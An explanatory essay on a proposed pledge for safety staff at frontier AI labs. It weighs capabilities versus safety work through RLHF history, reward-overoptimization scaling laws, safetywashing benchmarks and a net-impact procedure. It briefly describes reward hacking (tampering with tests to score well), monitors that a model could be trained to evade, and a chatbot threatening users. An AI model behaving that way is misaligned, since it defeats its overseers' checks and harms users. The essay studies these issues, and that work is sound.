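# A pledge for safety staff at frontier AI labs: refusing capabilities work and taking only net-positive projects

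## The pledge and the people it is for

In August 2026 or shortly before, an OpenAI researcher who writes as leogao proposed a pledge for people who work on safety at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He made the proposal in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where AI researchers and others have long argued about the risks of the technology. The comment is a few lines long, and he offered the wording as a draft that "goes something like this". It now has four items:

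1. The signer will not work on capabilities.
2. Before taking on any project, "even if it is billed as safety", the signer will consider whether it is net positive, and will work on it only if it is.
3. The signer recognises that capabilities work, or "fake safety", may lead to promotion sooner and win more esteem inside the lab, and undertakes to resist that pull.
4. The signer will keep in touch with people who work at no frontier lab and whose opinions on safety the signer respects, in order to expose their own theory of impact and ideas to criticism.

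The original proposal had only the first three items. A commenter replied that safety staff at big labs are "enablers for capabilities anyway" and would do better to quit. leogao answered that it depends on the work. He said some of it is net positive, but the average lab safety project is "probably bad", and telling them apart takes "a lot of thinking and epistemic virtue", which the pledge is meant to encourage. He added that signers would also need frequent contact with people outside the labs "who have good safety takes", and then edited the proposal to include this.

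He defined none of the terms. Capabilities work usually means work that mainly makes AI models more able or more useful. A project is net positive if it does more good than harm, counting all its effects, including any acceleration of AI development. "Fake safety" seems to mean work that is labelled as safety but does little to reduce risk. He also named no one to rule on hard cases, so each signer decides alone what counts as capabilities work and what counts as good. This makes the pledge easy to adopt, but an outsider would struggle to tell a broken promise from an honest misjudgement.

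### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees of a frontier lab whose stated job is to reduce the risks of its models. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and check whether the safeguards hold. Some deliberately train models to have a bad trait, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to test remedies on them. Others study how models work internally, or look for ways to supervise models whose work people cannot fully check.

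The career of william s, who worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2021 until he resigned in February 2024, gives an idea of the job from day to day. He began on a team that used language models to write critiques, so that one model could spot another's mistakes. He then refined an idea from a colleague, Nick Cammarata, into a method for having a language model explain "features", the patterns inside another model that correspond to something recognisable. After a promotion he managed four people who studied such features in context, and the team released an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. All of this would ordinarily be called safety work, but a customer might also pay for a model that reliably finds errors in another model's output. Most of the difficulties with the pledge arise from this overlap between safety work and commercially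 useful work.

Safety staff mostly do not choose their projects freely, so keeping a promise to work only on net-positive projects will sometimes mean refusing a manager. A new recruit usually joins a line of research that somebody else has set, and only fairly senior people have much room to start their own. Both answer to a chain of managers. In August 2026, OpenAI's research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to a company spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson was disputing a Financial Times report about the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The newspaper had reported that OpenAI gave the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams; OpenAI denied disbanding the team. On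 either account, researchers get their work through people the company appoints.

Capabilities staff work on larger training runs, better training methods and models that can carry out longer tasks, among other things. A project's main effect determines whether it is capabilities or safety work, and people who have thought about the distinction for years disagree on how sharp it is. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, took part in an earlier dispute over whether to ostracise capabilities researchers. He now thinks that he and the others should first have asked what they meant by alignment research and capabilities research, and whether they could "even draw a clear line between them". If he is right to doubt it, two conscientious people who sign a flat promise not to work on capabilities could draw the line in different places.

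### Four terms that the dispute depends on

Much of the argument about safety work refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model towards answers that people rate highly. In the standard version, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and training then adjusts the first model so that its answers score better with the second. Researchers use the term "goodharting" for a fault in which the model's score keeps rising while the thing it was supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse. Similarly, a café owner who adjusts a soup recipe by customer vote may find that saltier versions keep winning long after the salt has stopped improving the soup. leogao's own research on RLHF concerns this fault.

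A capability externality is the contribution that a safety project makes, intended or not, to more capable or more saleable models. An engineer who designs better brakes makes a car safer, and also makes it possible to sell a faster car. In the replies to leogao, one commenter gave the example of RLHF, which its proponents presented as a contribution to safety but which, in the commenter's view, "ended up speeding up the race a lot". Someone who accepts that can still think RLHF was worth having, but can't assume that a project has no downside because its purpose was safety.

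A theory of impact is a person's account of how their work leads to a better outcome. A lab researcher might reason that their method finds hidden faults in models, that their employer will use it on the next model, and that it will catch a dangerous fault before release. Any of these steps can fail. The method may not work on larger models, or the company may ignore what it finds or release the model anyway. Someone who works every day with colleagues who share the same theory may be slow to notice the weak step, which is presumably why leogao wanted people outside the labs to hear the theory.

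The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise. Giving up a seat on a crowded train to an elderly man helps him less if the person in the next seat was already getting up. The counterfactual is harder to determine for safety staff. If a researcher turns a project down, a colleague may do it instead, perhaps with less care, or the lab may drop it. If the researcher had never taken the job, the lab would probably have hired somebody else, and the researcher would have spent those years on something else. Whether a project is net positive depends on which of these is the baseline, and leogao's text leaves that open.

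### Why the question arises for this group

A good number of safety staff at frontier labs took the job because they thought the labs' main business was dangerous and hoped to make it less so. People who think this about an employer usually leave or never apply. In an earlier online discussion about whether lab safety researchers should take public positions, one participant called racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "really bad" and wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Another opposed any ban or pause on AI development, but supported "Leo speaking his mind" and thought it important that employees of OpenAI and other labs feel free to discuss these issues.

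A few forum comments are weak evidence of how common the worry is. Better evidence came on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them had signed it, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including Leo Gao of OpenAI. Nearly a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously, even though some of their most senior colleagues supported the statement.

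Despite its length, the list of signers does not show how many safety staff regard their employer's main activity as dangerous, and there seems to be no good survey that does. The signers asked for the means to slow down later, which a person can want without thinking that their present work does harm, and they include executives who direct capabilities work. They are also not a cross-section of the labs. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the best-known people signed at a far higher rate than the rest. The statement does show that concern about the pace of AI is respectable inside these companies.

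For those who do regard it that way, the choice of projects matters more than it would in most jobs. leogao's pledge is for employees who believe that the lab is dangerous and that their own presence makes it less so. An engineer who is content with the course of AI development has no use for it, and someone who thinks that no decent person should work at a frontier lab will quit or stay away. Whether the employees in between are right about their effect depends on the projects they take. If their work drifts towards making models more useful, through a series of assignments that each look reasonable, they end up strengthening the lab they came to restrain, and they may be the last to notice.

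Some critics think that no personal resolution can prevent this. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the labs' primary output as research that accelerates the capabilities of frontier models. It calls aspiring safety researchers' plans to "simply refuse to work directly on capabilities" noble but badly mistaken about the labs' priorities and incentives. leogao's proposal resembles these plans but adds a test for projects already labelled as safety work and an outside check on the person applying the test.

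### How it differs from company frameworks and codes of conduct

It is easy to confuse the labs' own written safety commitments with a pledge by their employees. The best known of these commitments are frontier safety policies, in which a company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

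Under these policies, a company names an ability that would pose a severe risk, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company commits to stronger protections against theft and misuse if a model comes close to that threshold. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, the company could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. Eight of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for updating their policies.

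None of the nine common elements in METR's comparison concerns which projects an individual employee may accept. An engineer could spend a career making models more capable without causing the company to breach its framework, as long as the tests and safeguards kept pace with the models. Conversely, a safety researcher could keep leogao's pledge at a company that had broken every commitment it had published.

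A code of conduct does bind individuals, but the employer writes it. Such codes typically cover confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the treatment of colleagues, and the company can enforce them through discipline or dismissal. Other documents that employees sign can put their compensation at risk. In 2024 OpenAI had to assure current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, regardless of any non-disparagement agreements they had signed. leogao's pledge has no comparable means of enforcement. The employer did not write it and has no duty to respect it, so a signer who turned down an assignment because of it would be relying on the manager's goodwill or on their own value to the firm.

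In 2018 DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, made the same pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as turntrout, a former Google DeepMind researcher, recalls in explaining why he left. A person who signs alongside their company may later have to decide what the pledge requires of them if the company stops following it. leogao's proposal would commit only individuals, so signers would face that question from the start.

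### Where the pledge stands

As of December 2026 the pledge is still a forum comment. It has no known sign-up page, no public list of signatories and no organisation behind it, and no lab is known to have adopted it. leogao has never "officially" pledged anything, though he says he has kept to roughly these constraints throughout his five years at OpenAI. Some of the people who replied liked the idea, some wanted different wording, and others thought it missed the point.

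Two other documents from the same period are easy to confuse with leogao's pledge. "Pacing the Frontier" has signatures, which leogao's proposal lacks, but its signers addressed a government and promised nothing about their own work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a conditional pledge and proposes testing it first in a survey of lab employees. Signers would agree to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab also signed, with both numbers left open. That pledge would bind nobody until enough people had signed, whereas leogao's would fully bind each signer immediately, even if nobody else signed.

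## Refusing capabilities work

The first item of the pledge is six words long and does not define its key term. When a commenter brought up RLHF, leogao said the pledge would have kept him from working directly on improving RLHF, on training "helpful, honest, harmless" assistants, and on model specifications, which set out how a lab's models should behave. He says he has never done any of this at OpenAI, despite many opportunities. The closest he came was his research on goodharting in RLHF, where he deliberately studied that problem rather than trying to improve RLHF in general.

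Many people at the labs would call all three excluded activities safety work. A harmless assistant refuses to help a poisoner, and a specification can tell a model not to deceive its users. But this work also turns a raw language model into a product, and leogao's examples suggest that he judges it by that effect, whatever it is called. Some critics also doubt the safety benefit. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as goals for alignment.

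Judging by these examples, the pledge allows a signer to find out how a training method fails but not to improve the method. leogao's own paper is a fair test of whether anyone can find a method's failures without also improving it.

### How reward overoptimization works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. They studied how far one can train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts human rankings, before the answers get worse. Researchers had often seen this happen. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story from OpenAI about a model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. But nobody had measured the effect carefully, because that takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive.

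The three researchers therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies were mostly much smaller than the gold model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score throughout. They did not use the gold score in the optimisation itself, since a real lab cannot see exactly what people want either.

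They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so the model itself does not change. The other way was the reinforcement learning of standard RLHF, which does change it. To put both on one scale, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

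- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the gain from each unit of distance and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. The gold score then rises to 1 at d = 2, falls back to zero at d = 4 and is negative after that, which means the chosen answers are worse than the original model's. In reinforcement learning the rise and the fall both take longer, because log d grows more slowly than d. The proxy score keeps rising long after the gold score starts to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still held.

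The true score rises and then falls, and noise explains part of this pattern. If the proxy's score is the true score plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring answer partly means picking an answer whose error happened to raise its score. When the true score and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but it can't make the true score fall.

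Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy being unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the proxy learns that longer is better, and optimisation pushes the model towards answers far longer than anyone would want. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments. They link α to noise and β to this failure on unfamiliar answers. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

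The paper is partly dated. It used language models from the GPT-3 family, and the researchers did not expect models that weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the formulas might stop holding once models could do so. The experiment also could not detect any gap between the answers people mark as better and what they really want, because the gold model's scores were defined as the truth.

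The basic finding has lasted, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fit about as well. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable score depends on the amount of preference data, which the original paper had not fully settled. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Taken literally, this means that a lab with 1,000 comparisons and no limit on K would need a trillion comparisons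 to double its gain.

This bears on leogao's distinction, because Aouad and colleagues give practical advice on making RLHF work better. They say a lab should let K grow in step with log M, since a smaller K forgoes improvement and a larger one risks overoptimizing. The 2022 paper already contained some practical guidance, such as the finding that a reward model barely beats chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. leogao kept to his distinction, but his results still helped others do the work he had declined to do. The distinction can therefore only cover what a signer works on directly. Any help that published results give to capabilities work has to be judged under the pledge's second item, the test of whether a project is net positive.

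### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF comes up often in this debate because some of its inventors were trying to make AI safe. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, is the fullest defence. Christiano, who led part of the early work at OpenAI, explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and why he did not regret it.

Christiano believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what a model does and train it towards what they judge good. He expected this to fail in cases that people can't judge, and his interest was in remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. These remedies build on the basic method, but most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to learn from expensive human judgements. At OpenAI his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to try the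 method with real people instead of simulated feedback, and the first project went surprisingly well. By 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving had completed a version for language models. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and others at OpenAI put it into them.

Christiano thinks the work on RLHF sped up AI only a little. In his view, plain imitation of good answers works nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thinks holding it back would have led people to underestimate language models for longer and then realize their mistake more abruptly. He compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against a better tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI in those years, including early language model training, accelerated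 AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He conceded that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

A commenter under the post was baffled that anyone would call RLHF unimportant to the business so soon after ChatGPT. As far as the commenter could tell, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF in the meantime except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it. Christiano replied that a convenient chat window, free access and a better underlying model had mattered more.

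The two then compared numbers and resolved some of their disagreement. The commenter was counting all investment in AI, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 percent to that. He guessed that its release had brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks, by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen, and neither had a way to check. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. The commenter took this as evidence of how a chatbot behaves without RLHF, but that relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others blamed poor training data.

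The commenter's better argument was that people who worked on RLHF had defended it inconsistently. They had said that it might well not happen without them, which made it worth doing, and also that others would have done it anyway, which made it harmless. Christiano can avoid this inconsistency because he claims only to have made RLHF happen sooner, which helped the research that came next. But then the acceleration also came sooner, and he has to weigh it against that benefit. Even *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* concedes that somebody else would probably have invented the method.

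A signer who refuses all capabilities work avoids this calculation, but someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities work, and the answer changes over time. When Christiano started working on RLHF, few people saw commercial value in it. In a later discussion, a commenter who doubted that RLHF had done much to start the race still said that a new paper making it twice as data-efficient would be "basically just a capabilities paper". A researcher who signed the pledge in 2017 could have worked on RLHF in good conscience and found a few years later that the pledge forbade the same project.

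### Measuring the overlap

Arguments about where safety work ends and capabilities work begins tend to go unresolved. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace them with measurement. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score. To do this, they took the models' results on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Then they ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical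 rankings and −100 percent reversed ones. They called any correlation under 40 percent low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Votes by human users | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
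| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, meant for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

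About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A lab could improve its score on any of these by training a bigger model, then report progress on safety. The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. Of two measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, and the root-mean-square calibration error only 20.1 percent. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, and that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

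The high figures for conversation quality and user votes support leogao's decision not to work on RLHF and helpful assistants. People prefer cleverer answers, so a model trained to please them will tend to look more capable. But the study ranked benchmarks, not the projects a signer has to choose between. A high correlation means that the problem will probably shrink as models grow, which is a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't show that working on the problem makes models more capable. As the team points out, a low correlation doesn't make a project worthwhile either. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier. The most awkward limitation for the pledge is that the team left out research on the inner workings of models and on detecting anomalies, which occupies many safety staff full-time, because neither field had well-established benchmarks.

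### Five kinds of project

leogao has not ruled on most of what safety staff work on in 2026, but his examples settle some cases and leave others open.

Tests for dangerous capabilities look permissible, because checking whether a model can help build a weapon measures an ability without adding to it. In the figures for weapons knowledge, the more capable models did worse, so people probably won't confuse progress here with general progress. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that researchers who hear what a model can dangerously do may get ideas for new capabilities. This seems a reason to be careful about who sees the results, but hardly enough to count testing as capabilities work. The tests can do harm in other ways. For example, OpenAI accidentally caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,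 while testing its own models' hacking abilities. An accident like that has to count against a project under the second item, even if the first item allows the project.

Monitoring, which means watching a model in use and flagging misconduct, also seems allowed. leogao's three exclusions all concern how the model itself behaves, and a monitor doesn't change the model. A good monitor does have a capability externality, because it lets a lab sell agents that act with less supervision, but much the same is true of anything that makes a product safer. That answer would change if the lab began training the model to avoid the monitor's flags, because the monitor would then act as a reward model and improving it would improve the training.

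If leogao's examples mean what they appear to, the pledge forbids fixing reward hacking. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by tampering with a test instead of repairing the program. The overoptimization in his paper is a special case of it. He was free to study the fault, but making reward models harder to exploit, which Gao and colleagues listed as future work, would make RLHF work better. Christiano hoped for this kind of work and tentatively judged it net positive, even though he expected it to make AI more useful. The first item's biggest drawback is that the people who understand the fault best would have to leave the repair to colleagues who haven't taken the pledge.

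People disagree about whether interpretability, the study of how models work internally, counts as capabilities work. In its favour, it doesn't change the model. Ellen objects that techniques for inspecting models help engineers turn them into products, and a tool that shows why a model makes a mistake is plainly useful to someone who wants to sell a model that makes fewer. Ren and colleagues' method can't settle the matter because the field had no established benchmarks for them to test. A reasonable signer might accept a project that looks for signs of deception and decline one that traces coding errors for the product team, even if both used the same tool.

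Automated alignment research, in which AI models do some of the work of making AI safe, is an even harder case for the pledge. Its supporters find it more tractable than solving the whole alignment problem by hand. But a model that can do good alignment research can probably do other research too, and may well be better at it. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, expected capabilities research to speed up before safety research, chiefly because it has clearer measures of success for a model to aim at. The pledge would seem to allow using an existing model to run alignment experiments, but it would not allow training a model to be a better researcher, whatever the research was for. A team that starts with the first may need to do the second before long.

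### Whether the two kinds of work come apart

Some of those who replied to leogao think such cases show that the whole exercise is misconceived. One commenter wrote, "Trying to avoid capability contributions also means avoiding alignment contributions." On this view, how to align a system depends on the details of how its makers build and train it, and nobody could have learned those details without building it. RLHF advanced both safety and capabilities, and the methods that succeed it will too. They conclude that only people willing to do capability work will influence how safe AI turns out to be.

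This argument has a lot of merit. Christiano made a similar one when he warned against an alignment community that avoids every problem whose solution would be useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, called the distinction between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy" in an article that Ellen quotes, and admitted to a rather poor record of predicting which research would help safety. Another of leogao's critics added that contributions to capabilities are easier to see than contributions to safety. People who try not to contribute to capabilities may therefore give up a lot of safety to avoid a little acceleration.

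Still, the objection is strongest against a stricter rule than leogao's. The commenter spoke of people who avoid contributing to capabilities "for a sufficiently paranoid definition" of the phrase. If publishing a paper that somebody may later use counts as a contribution, then nearly all alignment research is off limits, including leogao's. He ruled out only direct work on the training methods and the product, and he has evidently found other work to do for five years. The benchmark figures also suggest that safety and capabilities don't always improve together, since resistance to jailbreaks did not improve as models became more capable, and sycophancy got worse. A narrower version of the objection is still serious, because the most effective safety work in training the models that labs release may often be work the pledge forbids.

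The commenter who had blamed RLHF for speeding up the race agreed that avoiding capability work means avoiding alignment work, and was willing to accept that. They would prefer both to slow down while society builds its defences. The first item offers little to people at either end of this argument. It suits someone who thinks alignment and capability work can mostly be told apart and who distrusts their own judgement about the exceptions. A supporter of leogao's wording defended it by saying that people naturally overrate the good their work does and underrate its capability externalities, so a rule that leans the other way may correct for the bias.

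*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a stoppage in which signers could stay at work and refuse everything except safety projects. Like signers of this pledge, they would need to know which projects count as safety projects.

### Doing capabilities work on purpose

A few people who share leogao's fears openly do capabilities work and defend it. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Ishual and Bagiński, addressed people who work at the labs while believing that the race between them could end in human extinction. An Anthropic employee who replied called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless" and thought, with about 70 percent confidence, that a global moratorium on capability progress lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement. The employee still works on capabilities, and thinks this work is probably good on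 net because the value of Anthropic in particular having more influence outweighs the harm of acceleration.

The employee separates safety from capabilities without difficulty and chooses capabilities, so this case doesn't depend on whether the two can be separated. It rests on the beliefs that Anthropic would use its influence better than its rivals would and that stronger models bring it that influence. Both may be true. But Ellen noticed that staff at all three leading labs could use a similar argument, for moving faster than less cautious developers, while competing with one another. If they all do, each lab's gain in influence cancels out and the acceleration remains. The employee seems aware of this, and would probably quit on learning that large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way. But the employee doesn't believe that enough people elsewhere reason like this for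 such a coalition to form.

A more modest argument for taking such a job doesn't depend on which lab is best. A commenter replying to Ellen reasoned that somebody else would do the engineering about as well, but without the concern for safety. Worried engineers may also hear about developments that safety staff don't, and managers may find it harder to dismiss a warning from someone who doesn't work on safety. The value of these benefits depends on whether the engineers keep warning people after some years of successfully building the thing they fear.

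leogao's first item rules out both courses, even for someone whose reasoning is correct. An employee who is sure that capabilities work at their lab does more good than harm could pass the second item's test and would still have to refuse. That is presumably why the pledge has both items: the second relies on the signer's judgement, and the first is there for the occasions when an employer has given the signer every reason to judge badly.

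## Judging whether a project is net positive

If leogao is right that the average lab safety project is "probably bad", a signer can refuse all capabilities work and still do harm. So a lot depends on the second item, taking only net-positive projects, but leogao has not explained how he applies it.

Existing advice to AI researchers, charity donors and funders of biology covers most of what a signer would need. Put together, it gives a procedure with six steps:

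1. List everything the project would change, inside the lab and outside it.
2. Work out what would happen if the signer turned the project down.
3. Estimate the safety benefit and the capability externality against that baseline.
4. Correct the estimate for error and optimism.
5. Accept or refuse, using a standard chosen in advance.
6. Write down what would reverse the decision.

Suppose a manager asks a researcher to build a monitor that flags coding agents (AI models that write and run programs on their own) when they misreport their test results. This is typical of the projects that the first item seems to allow.

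### What the project would change

The benefits are that the lab will catch some false reports and its researchers will learn when models are likely to make them. The main capability externality is that customers will trust the agents with more work. The lab's engineers will also get a steady supply of failures to fix.

False reassurance is easier to overlook. A commenter under *Notes on risk compensation* argued that a project that reduces risk still does harm overall if people believe it has reduced risk by far more than it has and nobody corrects them. A monitor that catches half of all false reports could cause this kind of harm if managers assume it catches nearly all of them and stop checking the agents' work.

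*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers researchers a questionnaire about existential risk called an X-Risk Sheet. They use it to explain, among other things, how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and whether the safety gain is merely a consequence of a capability gain. The sheet makes it harder to forget an effect, but it can't ensure candid answers, and the person filling it in usually wants to do the work. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed sheet, with the answer that the work hastens AI only as any comprehensive model of society might. The answer also mentions possible misuse by bad actors.

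### What would happen otherwise

For someone already at a lab, the baseline for a single project is what she would otherwise do with her time and what the lab would do with the project without her. Suppose she builds a monitor that a colleague would otherwise have built six months later. Her work gives the lab six extra months of use, so she should count six months' worth of both the benefit and the externality.

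In practice people often apply this reasoning only to the harm. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* describes a rough consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. Its author thinks the best argument for this is that somebody else will probably do the same work, likely within six months. The author mostly agrees, but still thinks a little about such effects and has avoided some work because of them. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the safety company Conjecture, is more critical. It lists the argument that others will soon do the work anyway as "dangerous argument 1", with downsides much greater than they seem.

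The replaceability argument is sound, but it justifies less than its users want. If a colleague would do the project anyway, a researcher adds little benefit as well as little harm by taking it on, and she might as well do something else unless her version would differ from the colleague's. For example, she might keep the monitor's flags out of the agents' training, where the colleague would not.

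### Estimating the benefit and the externality

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that a researcher measure how much her method improves both a safety metric and ordinary measures of capability, such as accuracy on a standard test. If both go up together, her method may have improved safety no more than the next, larger model would have anyway. In their example, image classifiers generally get better at anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data) as they become more accurate. Some methods improve anomaly detection without adding much accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count only that kind of gain as a clear improvement in safety.

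A project's effect on capabilities is easier to measure than its effect on safety, because capability tests largely agree with one another, while safety tests often don't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. Benchmarks for the same capability gave similar rankings, but for refusal, safety detection and bias the correlations were often close to zero or negative. A gain on one safety test may therefore not carry over to another with the same name. The tests aren't necessarily bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

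Small samples also make it harder to judge whether a project is net positive. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. The correlation between scores on two of the benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models, but +0.02 with 18. A researcher who had seen only the first seven might have reported a trade-off that wasn't there.

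Labs can also count a capability gain as a safety benefit. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Scores on the BBQ questions whose context settles the answer correlate strongly with general capability, at 76.8 percent. The BBQ paper presented these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind and other developers have reported scores on them as a safety result.

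Some externalities come through money and publicity, which no benchmark captures. In their argument over ChatGPT, Christiano and his critic estimated such effects by converting extra investment into weeks of faster progress. Christiano also usefully pointed out that the shares of credit for investment in AI can't add up to more than 100 percent. Many things have driven that investment, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the surprising success of the underlying technology, and Christiano thought that under his critic's way of assigning credit, the shares would add up to far more than that.

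### How much safety is worth how much capability

The two estimates need a common unit, which here is a month of a good researcher's work. Suppose the researcher thinks the monitor would advance safety as much as 5 months spent entirely on reducing risk, and would advance capabilities as much as 20 months spent entirely on capabilities. Capabilities would then account for 80 percent of the project's effect.

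Whether the project is net positive depends on the exchange rate between safety and capabilities. One commenter on leogao's proposal guessed that a unit of safety does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm. At that rate, the monitor's 20 units of capabilities cancel one of its 5 units of safety, for a net of +4. At one to one, the net is −15. If a unit of safety is worth r units of capabilities, a project is net positive when capabilities make up less than r/(r + 1) of its total units.

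| Units of capabilities that cancel one unit of safety | Capabilities share at which a project starts to fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 32 | 97% |

The commenter did not explain the figure of 20, but two simple models suggest how somemight derive such a number. In one, from the Effective Altruism Forum, the chance of a good outcome depends on the world's ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort, so a project helps if its own ratio is better than the world's. If 3 percent of the world's effort goes into safety, a project helps as long as less than 97 percent of its effort goes into capabilities, which is the last row of the table. A project split evenly between the two would easily qualify. Critics replied that the world's ratio may be so bad that a project can improve on it and still do harm. They also doubted that the ratio decides the outcome, since a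 few capabilities researchers might build something lethal before a much larger number of safety researchers found a remedy.

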